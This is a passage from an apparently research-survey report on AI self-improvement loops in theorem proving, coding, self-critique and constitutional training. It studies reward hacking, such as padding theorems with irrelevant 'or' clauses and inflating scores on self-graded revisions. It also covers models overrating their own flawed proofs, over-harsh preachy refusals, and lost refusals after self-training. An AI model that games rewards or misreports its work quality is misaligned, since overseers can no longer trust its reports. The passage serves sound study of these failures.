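Without the guide, the questioner wrote far more problems that the solver could learn from, but the solver proved fewer targets. The new theorems became long and convoluted, with conclusions nearly ten times as long as those in the target set. The share with an "or" in the conclusion rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets.

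A theorem of the form "A or B or C" follows from any one of its parts, so the questioner could probably make a theorem awkward by combining one provable claim with several irrelevant ones. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the solver would learn little that helped with the targets. The questioner would be hacking its reward even though the solver's reward is exact.

Removing the guide lowered the fitted ceiling from 67.1% to 65.5%. This difference alone is weak evidence that the guide helps, because the ceiling varied by about 1.1% when the team refitted it to random halves of the data. Stronger evidence is that the version with the guide was ahead throughout training.

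When the questioner also stopped seeing the unsolved targets, the loop did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. It still produced many difficult problems, but they were unrelated to what the solver needed to learn.

Freezing the questioner prevents it from learning to exploit the reward, but the solver gradually mastered the kinds of theorem that the frozen questioner wrote, so the supply of useful problems shrank. This version beat ordinary reinforcement learning. At least over this run, it did worse than training the questioner without a guide, even though the unguided questioner partly exploited its reward.

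The questioner's theorems resemble the subquestions in Christiano and colleagues' amplification, since each one should help with a harder target. But the solver only trains on the answers instead of combining them into a proof of the target, so the method relies on the techniques carrying over. Some evidence suggests that they do. Among the last 300 targets solved, the related theorems became more useful for training as the solver approached a proof.

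### When the solver stops varying its answers

The questioner also depends on variety in the solver's attempts. If the solver proves a theorem with probability $s$, the chance that eight independent attempts include both a success and a failure is

$$1-s^8-(1-s)^8.$$

This is 99% when $s=0.5$ but 8% when $s$ is 0.01 or 0.99. A solver that almost always gives the same proof for a theorem either nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on it, so the questioner earns almost no reward, whichever theorem it writes.

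Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a method that compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. The solver's entropy collapsed, its success rates clustered near 0 and 1, and the questioner stopped learning. The loop's fitted ceiling was essentially the same as with CISPO alone, so the generated problems did not meaningfully raise it.

Their preferred method is a version of REINFORCE that makes correct proofs more likely and doesn't learn directly from failed ones. It also skips problems the solver already proves more than half the time, so it doesn't keep reinforcing familiar proofs. The solver's entropy stayed stable when the questioner supplied new problems, but slowly declined when the same method trained on the targets alone. New problems can therefore preserve the solver's variety, but only if enough remains for the questioner to learn what to write.

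### Rise and collapse on programming tasks

A loop can also become unstable without a questioner. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B with plain REINFORCE on competitive programming tasks, where a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the tests and 0 if it failed. Pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

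Lin argues that training narrows the model around brittle patterns and overwrites its broader programming ability. The collapse doesn't look like the judge hacking in earlier sections, because the measured reward itself fell. Rad and colleagues' theory doesn't predict it either, because an exact checker has $J=1$ and bad answers should steadily disappear.

That curve comes from a single run, so Lin also ran ten consecutive campaigns of 20 steps each, with several random seeds. In the plain version, each campaign continued from the end of the previous one. With early stopping, each continued from the previous campaign's best checkpoint and ran for three steps more than the previous campaign had taken to peak. Lin also replaced REINFORCE with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which rewards an answer according to how much it beats the average for the same problem.

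| Training method, Qwen-2.5-7B | Final pass@1 (%) | 95% interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8 | 5.2–18.3 | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2 | 14.1–28.0 | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7 | 15.7–25.1 | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0 | 0.0–28.1 | 3 |

The untrained model scored 25.0%, so none of these averages shows any improvement over doing nothing. GRPO and early stopping mostly limited the damage.

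GRPO preserved more than REINFORCE from one campaign to the next, but performance still fell almost as much within a campaign. The average drop from peak to end was 16.5 points with GRPO and 17.6 with REINFORCE. When Lin combined GRPO with early stopping, two seeds finished about three points above GRPO alone. The third was still at 33% to 34% after nine campaigns but fell to zero in the tenth, a failure that remained unsolved.

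KL penalties didn't help. In a preliminary test with 50-step campaigns, two versions with a penalty ended every campaign at 10% or lower. The penalty kept the model close to its state at the start of the campaign, and Lin argues that this was harmful when the previous campaign had already damaged the model.

The short campaigns may contain much less collapse than the drops from their peak to final scores suggest, because the scores are noisy. If a model didn't change at all but its measured score varied randomly around a constant level with a standard deviation of 9 points, the best of 20 measurements would exceed the last by about 17 points on average, and by more than 20 points in roughly 37% of campaigns. In the actual campaigns, the average drop was about 17 points, and 36% to 38% of campaigns dropped by more than 20 points.

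Other results also suggest noise. The checkpoint labelled as collapsed, from step 150 of the long run, scored 41% at the start of a new campaign before falling to zero. After five campaigns of plain REINFORCE, models averaged 12.3% on one set of held-out Python problems and 41.5% on another, whereas an untrained 32B model scored 37.7% and 34.2% on the same two sets.

Lin's experiments show that this training was unstable and often harmful, but they don't establish that a steep rise and fall is typical. The longer R-Zero run with true answers is clearer evidence that performance can decline under a correct reward. Lin limits the claim to small Qwen models, programming tasks and these training methods. Even on the 3B model, GRPO kept only part of its advantage. It scored 6.8%, above REINFORCE at 4.9% but below the 9.5% for REINFORCE with a controller that decided between campaigns which checkpoint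 to keep.

### Filtering the problems or improving the reward

When the model writes its own problems, a program can check both the problems and the answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of these two checks. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both questioner and solver. The questioner wrote a Python function with an input, and the solver predicted the output. A filter ran each program twice and kept it only if it worked and produced the same output both times.

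The solver earned a reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its own other attempts. The questioner earned more when the solver failed, with failure judged against either the true output or the output the questioner had claimed. The team repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators, in which every valid program returns one unambiguous integer.

| Solver's reward | Questioner's standard | Python, filter on (%) | Python, filter off (%) | Small language, filter on (%) | Small language, filter off (%) |
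|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 71 | 0.2 | 61 | 50 |
| True output | Its own claim | not tested | 0.6 | not tested | 58 |
| Agreement | True output | 67 | 0.2 | 63 | 38 |
| Agreement | Its own claim | 67 | 0.7 | 60 | 18 |

The untrained model scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the small language. With the filter, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding true outputs, but every Python run collapsed without it.

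Without the filter, the questioner wrote programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or side effects. No prediction is reliably correct for such a program, so the solver learns very little even from a reward based on running it. Rewarding agreement has the added problem that the solver can earn full reward by settling on any consistent answer, as described in the section on majority voting.

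Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is sufficient for stability and that no reward is sufficient without one. Their Python results support this, but the general claim is too strong. In the small language, the solver rewarded for true outputs stayed near its starting accuracy even without the filter. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, training on majority answers collapsed even though the problems came from real competitions. Valid problems probably keep this kind of training stable for longer when the solver can work out most of the answers, as it could in these Python tasks.

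They then let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rejected programs through the filter, with agreement as the solver's reward. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, the gap between the reward and real accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at $\varepsilon=0.20$ but fell to 0.4% at $\varepsilon=0.40$. Even at $\varepsilon=0.40$, an average over several kinds of task remained slightly above its starting value, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

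The effect of a leak in the filter depends on how many of the questioner's programs are bad. If the filter accepts every good program and 5% of bad ones, bad programs make up about 5% of the training set when half of the questioner's programs are bad, and almost half when 95% are. A questioner that gets worse during training can therefore greatly increase the share of bad programs in the training set, even if the filter doesn't change.

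With the strict filter, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly until step 440, and then stalled. By the end, less than 1% of the questioner's programs entered the training set, mainly because few were of suitable difficulty for the solver. Loosening the filter to allow a 5% leak after 150 steps reduced accuracy at step 500 to 48%, compared with 69% for the run that kept the strict filter.

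Filtering problems can prevent collapse without preventing a plateau. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems, which worked for Wang and colleagues when R-Zero ran short of useful questions.

### DeepSeekMath-V2's trained verifier

Large systems have more ways to get around these limits. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language, for which no exact checker exists. They built a judge instead and kept training it as the proof-writing model improved.

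Models wrote proofs for 17,503 competition problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier learned to predict those scores, but it could correctly give a bad proof a low score while inventing the faults it described. The mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned from those scores to check whether the faults were real.

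The proof writer then trained with the verifier's score as its main reward. It also had to assess its own proof, and its total reward was

$$R=0.76\,R_{\text{proof}}+0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}.$$

A wrong proof earns a reward of 0.24 if the model scores it as 0 and gives a sound explanation, but nothing if the model scores it as perfect. This encourages the model to report its mistakes. Before such training, it tended to label its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them.

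In each iteration, the verifier trained before the proof writer. New proofs contained subtler errors, so the verifier needed new training examples. At first, people labelled these with help from the models. In the last two iterations, an automatic procedure replaced the human labellers. It collected many independent analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier check any faults they reported. A proof received a low score if enough analyses found a confirmed fault and a score of 1 if none did. The procedure could discard the remaining proofs.

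The extra computation helps most with faults that are hard to find but easy to confirm. If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a fault, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 independent analyses will find it. Repeated analyses don't help if the model can never find that kind of fault.

The structure resembles Meta-Rewarding, where the meta-judge became badly biased within two rounds. Here, however, human experts set the standard for both the verifier and the meta-verifier, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements. This link to expert judgement probably matters more than having an additional judge.

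Using a large amount of computation per problem, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own verifier. They show that a trained verifier can support a very capable system. However, Shao and colleagues give results for the final model, not for each iteration, so it is unclear whether the gains were slowing.

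### AlphaProof and its successors

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, is closer to AlphaGo Zero. It combined a 3-billion-parameter network with a search that tries different proof steps in Lean (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). The network learned from the proofs the search found, and the improved network then guided further searches.

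AlphaProof started with much more outside material than the small loops. Its network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and from 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. A language model then translated about a million human-written problems into 80 million Lean statements. The system tried to prove or disprove each one, so even a mistranslation could provide useful training.

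The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), and success on held-out problems rose consistently throughout. As expected from successful distillation, the final network could solve about 30% of historical IMO problems with only 300 search steps, a rate earlier versions couldn't match even with far more search.

For difficult problems, AlphaProof generates many variants of the problem and trains on those before trying again.

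| Computation for each problem | IMO problems solved (%) | Putnam problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, and together with a separate geometry system it scored in the silver-medal range. The table shows diminishing returns but no collapse or clear ceiling: ten times as much training on variants added 4 points on IMO problems and 11 on Putnam problems.

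By 2026, general language models had overtaken the original AlphaProof. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave existing models access to Lean and let them revise a proof until Lean accepted it or the budget ran out. With GPT-5.5, this method solved 670 of 672 Putnam problems. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO and settled eight problems that a public collection of research conjectures listed as open. It also proved 78 of 100 already solved conjectures from the same collection, compared with AlphaProof's 50. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, it did better in one attempt than the basic version of AlphaProof Nexus, AlphaProof's 2026 successor, did in three.

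OpenAI's results suggest the same. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions by its model Astra to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with Lean proofs for all ten.

An exact checker is still valuable for such strong models. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that in an earlier DeepMind project on Erdős problems, only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions graded by reviewers were "meaningfully correct". Lean would reject the faulty proofs, but it can't check whether a formal statement captures the intended problem. For example, Moalla and colleagues' system found a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians proved long ago, because the Lean version omitted a necessary condition.

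### What small plateaus imply for frontier models

The systems that train models differ greatly in how much outside information they use.

| System | What checks the answers | Where the problems come from | Other outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Lean | 3,323 existing problems and the questioner's own | Other models filtered the problems and supplied 2,048 examples of the guide's format; people refined the guide's instructions |
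| *Survive or Collapse*, Python | Python, or agreement between answers | 32 starting tasks and the questioner's own | None beyond the program that runs the code |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | A trained verifier | 17,503 competition problems | Expert grades for proofs and for the verifier's analyses |
| AlphaProof | Lean | About a million human-written problems, translated into 80 million statements | 300,000 steps from human-written proofs |

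A plateau in a small loop mostly shows that one model, with one training method and one supply of problems, has stopped improving. Pu and colleagues' model ran out of suitable tasks after a few hundred steps, but AlphaProof had millions of problems that it hadn't written itself. Lin's campaigns used only 50 training problems each. A stronger starting model also finds correct answers to harder problems, so the next round has correct answers to reward. Developers of frontier systems can change the model, the training method and the problems when progress slows, whereas an experiment usually holds them fixed.

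The 2026 results show that frontier progress in mathematics has continued well past the levels where these small loops stalled, but they aren't direct evidence that self-improvement loops caused it. Moalla and colleagues' system doesn't update the model's weights, so it demonstrates amplification without distillation. AlphaProof is better evidence for the loop itself, because Hubert and colleagues tracked held-out performance while the network trained on its own proofs.

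## Repeated self-critique and constitutional training

No program can check an essay or a piece of advice the way Lean checks a proof. A model can still criticise its own draft and rewrite it, and developers can then train it to give the rewritten answer directly. Training can only pass on improvements that the rewriting has made, so it makes sense to start with experiments that rewrite answers without changing the model's weights. Each pass in these experiments is called a revision, since a round includes training.

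### Self-Refine

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write a draft, comment on it, and rewrite it to address the comments. The prompt for each revision included all the earlier drafts and comments. The process ended after four revisions, or earlier if the model found nothing left to improve.

Self-Refine tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, and having the models revise their own outputs clearly helped on six. In one of these, the model had to write a sentence that included up to 30 given concepts. The average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three revisions, so each revision added less than the one before. People also preferred ChatGPT's revised outputs to all four unrevised samples they were compared with, so the gains don't come only from having more attempts.

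The exception was school mathematics, where no model gained more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT solved about 75% of the problems, but its feedback on 94% of its solutions was that everything looked good, so it must have approved at least three quarters of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose by at least 5 points when an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong.

Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed revisions of programs and mathematics solutions, and found that most failed because of the model's criticism rather than its rewriting. The model located the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and suggested a bad fix in 61%. It carried out good advice badly in only 6%.

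### Revising answers to reasoning problems

Some early studies reported large gains from self-correction on reasoning problems too. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced several of these gains to experimenters using the answer key to stop revision once an answer was correct, which prevented the model from changing correct answers to wrong ones. The gains disappeared when Huang's team removed the key.

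| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K, first answer | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | CommonsenseQA, first answer | Revision 1 | Revision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-3.5 was tested on the full question sets and the other models on samples of 200 questions, so some of the smaller losses could be due to chance. With another critique prompt, GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point on each test. The evidence that revision didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowered scores, except for Llama-2 and for GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA. The wrong options in CommonsenseQA often look relevant, and asking a model to look for problems may lead it to switch to one.

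With the answer key, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonsenseQA, repairing 57% of its errors. Random guessing would do almost as well. The questions have five options, so a model that guessed a new option after each wrong answer would repair half of its errors in two revisions.

The gains from self-correction on writing tasks also depend on how clear the first prompt is. Using the original prompts for the task with 30 concepts, Huang and colleagues found that self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. But the first prompt stated the requirements less clearly than the critique prompt did. When they put clear instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1.

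A little arithmetic explains why revision can hurt a strong model. Let $a_t$ be accuracy after $t$ revisions, $r$ the share of wrong answers that each revision repairs, and $d$ the share of correct answers that it spoils. If the two rates stay fixed,

$$a_{t+1}=(1-d)\,a_t+r\,(1-a_t),\qquad\text{which approaches}\qquad \frac{r}{r+d}.$$

Revision raises a model's accuracy only while that accuracy is below the point where revision spoils as many correct answers as it fixes wrong ones. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, or about 21 correct answers for every wrong one. To keep its accuracy from falling, the share of wrong answers it fixed would have to be about 21 times the share of correct answers it spoiled.

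### Scores that rise without the quality

A model that grades its own revisions may rate them as improvements when they are not. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured this over ten revisions in translation, constrained writing and mathematics. At each step the model kept the new version only if it gave it a better score than the old one. The paper defined self-bias as the model's score minus the true score, averaged over examples.

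For Yoruba-to-English translation, scores ran from −25 to 0. One human rater scored 50 translations from before and after the ten revisions and found no measurable improvement, but GPT-4's self-bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. In one example, the correct translation describes mice that used to be diabetic, but GPT-4's translation described four rats developing diabetes. Two revisions left that error in place and mostly changed words such as "said" to "clarified" and "elaborated". GPT-4 raised its score for the translation from −11 to 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

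The rule for keeping revisions would produce some of this growth even if the model had no preference for its own writing. Suppose all eleven versions are equally good and the model's scores contain independent random errors with standard deviation $e$. The highest of the eleven scores will exceed the true score by about $1.6e$ on average. A related test by Xu and colleagues fits this explanation. When Llama-2 7B picked the best of its own translations, its bias grew from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

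Random error is only part of the explanation. In another experiment, models paraphrased a different system's translations in their own style. The paraphrases were generally worse, but the models scored them as improvements. Successive revisions did improve fluency, as measured automatically, but not accuracy.

Most of the problem went away when the criticism came from an outside program that could see a reference translation. The program marked the location, type and severity of each error but did not give the correction. With this help, GPT-4 fixed the sentence about the mice in two revisions, and the human score rose from −11 to −1. Larger models were also less biased. Self-bias levelled off after about five revisions in Llama-2 70B but kept growing in the 7B and 13B versions.

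In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) compared a model's scores with those of people who used the same grading rubric. The model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, revised 23 personal essays from college applications five times and also scored them. Three human graders scored each version from 1 to 10, and no grader saw two versions of the same essay from the same run.

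The scores GPT-3.5 gave as judge rose and then levelled off well above the human scores, which fell at the last revision. Pan's team call this in-context reward hacking because it happens within a conversation and without training. The human judges and the model still agreed about improvements in grammar and punctuation, but not about depth, detail or style. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores rose in the later revisions.

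The shared conversation seems to have caused most of the inflation. When GPT-3.5 judged each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, although a test with 23 essays could easily miss a moderate gap. Using a judge that hasn't seen the conversation is an easy precaution, but it protects less once training begins, because a model can learn to write answers that a fresh judge also overrates, as in the GSM8K audit.

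### What changed with newer models

Newer models can correct themselves when answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models one chance to revise their answers. On SAT problems, which involve finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Revision helped less on BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

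The last column below applies the formula above to their results, holding the rates fixed. This is optimistic because errors that survive one revision are probably harder to repair.

| Task and model | First answer (%) | After one revision (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) | Correct answers spoiled (%) | Limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 73 | 0 | 100 |
| SAT, Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 50 | 6 | 89 |
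| BBEH without options, DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3 | 47.0 | 22 | 7 | 76 |
| BBEH with options, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 20 | 38 | 34 |
| Humanity's Last Exam with options, DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 17 | 63 | 22 |

In the last row, accuracy rose by almost half even though the model changed most of its correct answers. The model seems to have been choosing answers again more than finding mistakes, and further revisions would add little.

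Some apparent corrections change only an answer's format. If a grading program can't parse the first answer but can parse the second, it records a correction even when the first answer was already right. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated changes in content from changes in format in small and medium-sized models, and found that format accounted for almost all of the variation in measured gains.

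In late 2025, unaided revision still improved models' answers very little on longer tasks with no single answer. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, from mathematics to law essays. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if it met all of them.

| Answers that met every requirement (%) | First answer | After four revisions, unaided | After four revisions with the checklist | After four revisions with a list of unmet items |
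|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |

Unaided revision changed GPT-5's score from 27.5% to 29.1% and DeepSeek-R1's from 8.1% to 7.9%. When the models received half of the unmet checklist requirements, they fixed those and mostly missed the rest. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can revise but can't identify what to revise. However, the checklist also makes the task much clearer, and the models might have done far better on the first attempt if they had seen it then.

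Stronger critics help, but additional revisions can still lower accuracy. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models revised their reasoning up to four times, and accuracy dropped at least once in nine of eleven set-ups. With GPT-5.4 on graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 87.9% after one critique, 94.4% after two, 93.9% after three and 94.9% after four. The paper attributes the drops partly to critics that object to correct steps or have nothing useful to add to a nearly correct solution.

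Weaker models may have more to gain from self-correction. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one did, perhaps because their errors were shallower. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), small Qwen2.5 models kept correcting wrong answers over successive revisions and changed few correct answers to wrong ones.

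More elaborate procedures limit the damage from a bad revision. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes one for mathematics, adapted from DeepSeekMath-V2. The model writes a pool of solutions, checks each several times and averages the scores. It then revises the best solutions using the checks that scored them lowest, and adds the results to the pool. The old solutions stay in the pool, so a bad revision does harm only if the model scores it too highly. Shao and colleagues also trained their model, DeepSeekMath-V2, for this kind of checking, whereas most of the experiments above relied on prompts alone.

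The wider field has moved the same way. Chen and colleagues report that almost every new system they surveyed bases its criticism on something outside the model, such as a search result or a program's output.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used self-critique to train an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why. The human guidance on harm came from a short list of written principles, called the constitution, and some worked examples, rather than from human judgements of which answers were harmful.

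They started with a 52-billion-parameter model trained only to be helpful, and gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using one of 16 principles chosen at random. They then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on all four revisions, together with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

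In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model compared them using a randomly chosen principle, such as preferring what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. Its probabilities for the two answers became the training labels for a reward model, which Bai's team call a preference model. Labels for helpfulness still came from people. Reinforcement learning then trained the fine-tuned model to score highly on the preference model.

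The first revision removed most of the harmful content, and the next three made smaller changes. Average harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while scores that measured only helpfulness fell. These scores came from preference models trained on human judgements, and Bai and colleagues warn that such scores become less reliable at higher values.

In one example, the model kept revising an answer that had little left to fix. A user asked how to steal from a grocery store, and the first revision advised against theft and suggested food banks. The model's second critique described this answer as perfect, but the model still rewrote it slightly. Its third critique was that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which the answer already did. Its fourth was that mentioning illegality might be too intense for young children, so the model removed the point.

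The critiques were often inaccurate, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Large models did about equally well when they rewrote the answer without a critique. Constitutional revision may therefore avoid the weakness Huang's team found in reasoning, because a model can remove instructions for a crime without locating a subtle error.

Reinforcement learning improved harmlessness further, but too much of it made the model overly harsh or formulaic, and the model began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, the model rejected the idea and then reassured the user of their own worth, which reads as rather preachy.

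Rewording the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help, as did making the labels less confident. When the labelling model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the team limited them to between 40% and 60%. A preference model usually turns a difference in scores $\Delta$ into a probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Matching a 99% label therefore requires a difference of 4.6, while matching a 60% label requires only 0.4, which leaves much less reward for extreme answers.

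Crowdworkers judged the final models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasiveness.

### The Llama 3-8B replication

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model. The model criticised and revised its answers to harmful questions, and Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the revisions. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers, GPT-4o chose the less harmful one in each pair, and Zhang trained it on about 5,000 of these choices with DPO.

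The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, a relative reduction of about 40%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 6.05 to 5.46, or nearly 10%. Most of that loss came in the second turn, where the score dropped by a full point. One possible cause is a lack of ordinary requests in the fine-tuning data. Bai's team had included such requests to preserve helpfulness, but Zhang doesn't mention any.

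The final model also produced degenerate text. After a normal answer, it would repeatedly offer further help and wish the user a great day. Zhang traced this to the first stage, where many revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. In this explanation, the model learned to repeat whatever came at the end of an answer. Zhang calls this model collapse, but the model copied a common flaw in its training data within one generation, whereas in the process Shumailov and colleagues described, rare material disappears over several generations.

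Zhang argues that a small model can't tell meaningless repetition from meaningful content, that larger models don't have this problem, and that self-improvement emerges only with size. The emoji explanation is plausible, but Zhang didn't remove the emojis and retrain to confirm it. The explanation by size has much weaker support, because Zhang trained no larger model, and Bai's 52B model was trained on different data with a different algorithm. The larger model's revisions may also have contained fewer emojis. Zhang's experiment on one 8B model shows that unfiltered revisions can be bad training data, but it provides little evidence of how the risk changes with size.

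### Several revisions or several generations

Neither experiment shows what would happen over many rounds of constitutional training. In Bai's first stage, one unchanging model wrote all four revisions before any training began, so the process had four steps of amplification followed by one distillation. In a loop with several generations, each newly trained model would write the critiques, revisions and comparisons for the next. As future work, Bai and colleagues suggested a version of this in which new AI comparisons would keep the preference model up to date as the assistant changed. Zhang also trained only one generation, and used GPT-4o for the comparisons.

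A fixed model that misapplies a principle makes the same mistake throughout, and the developers can look for it in one set of revisions. But if each generation trains on the previous one's revisions, a small mistake can change how the next generation applies the principle.

When a self-critique loop uses a constitution, every generation works from the same written rules, so one generation's mistake never becomes part of them. People can also read the rules and correct them, as Bai's team did when the model became too harsh. A loop that rewards a model's confidence in its own answers has no comparable standard.

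But a fixed text can still be interpreted in different ways. In Pan's experiment, people and GPT-3.5 had the same rubric, with sample essays and scores to calibrate them, and still came to disagree about everything except grammar and punctuation. A fixed text probably limits drift best where it leaves little to interpret, and words such as "harmful" and "ethical" leave a lot. Meta-Rewarding offers some evidence of drift across generations, because its judge came to give higher scores to the same model's answers even though the grading criteria were still in the prompt.

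Chen and colleagues distinguish loops that improve a system against a fixed outside evaluator from loops that also change their own criteria. A constitutional loop in which the newest model is the judge falls between the two, because the written criteria stay the same while the evaluator changes. Developers could instead have the original model judge every generation's answers. This would keep the interpretation of the constitution fixed and still provide new comparisons, but later generations could learn to exploit a judge that doesn't change.

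Having every generation judge the same set of old answers could also measure the drift directly. Each generation's verdicts should be compared with the first generation's, not just the previous one's. If each generation newly rejected 3% of the answers that the one before still accepted, no single step would look alarming, but after ten generations the judge would reject 26% of the answers that the first one had accepted.

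## Loss of refusals and other shifts in values during self-training

Most self-improvement loops train on mathematics or code, and their rewards don't depend on how the model responds to harmful requests. In several experiments, models still came to refuse such requests much less often, even though the training data contained nothing harmful.

### What researchers can measure

Most studies of value drift count how often a model refuses harmful requests. Others compare how it treats men and women, or look for a political slant in its text. A few give the model open-ended questions and use another model to rate its answers for an attitude such as sycophancy or contempt for people.

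None of these tests measures all of a model's values. A refusal rate doesn't distinguish a model that detects harm from one that declines any request containing an alarming word, so a very high rate can also be a fault. A bias test covers only the groups and situations its designers included, and an attitude a model states in conversation may not affect what it does as an agent. Benchmarks also define safety differently, so a change in score on one test is more informative than a comparison of scores between tests.

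### Misevolution during training on code

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. The term covers agents that change their memory, tools or workflow as well as their weights. To study changes in weights, they tested published models trained with Absolute Zero, in which one model writes coding tasks and solves them while Python checks the results.

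The first three columns of the table below show the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge rated safe. The last column shows how often the model refused to write malicious programs.

| Before → after self-training (%) | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Malicious programs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
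| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

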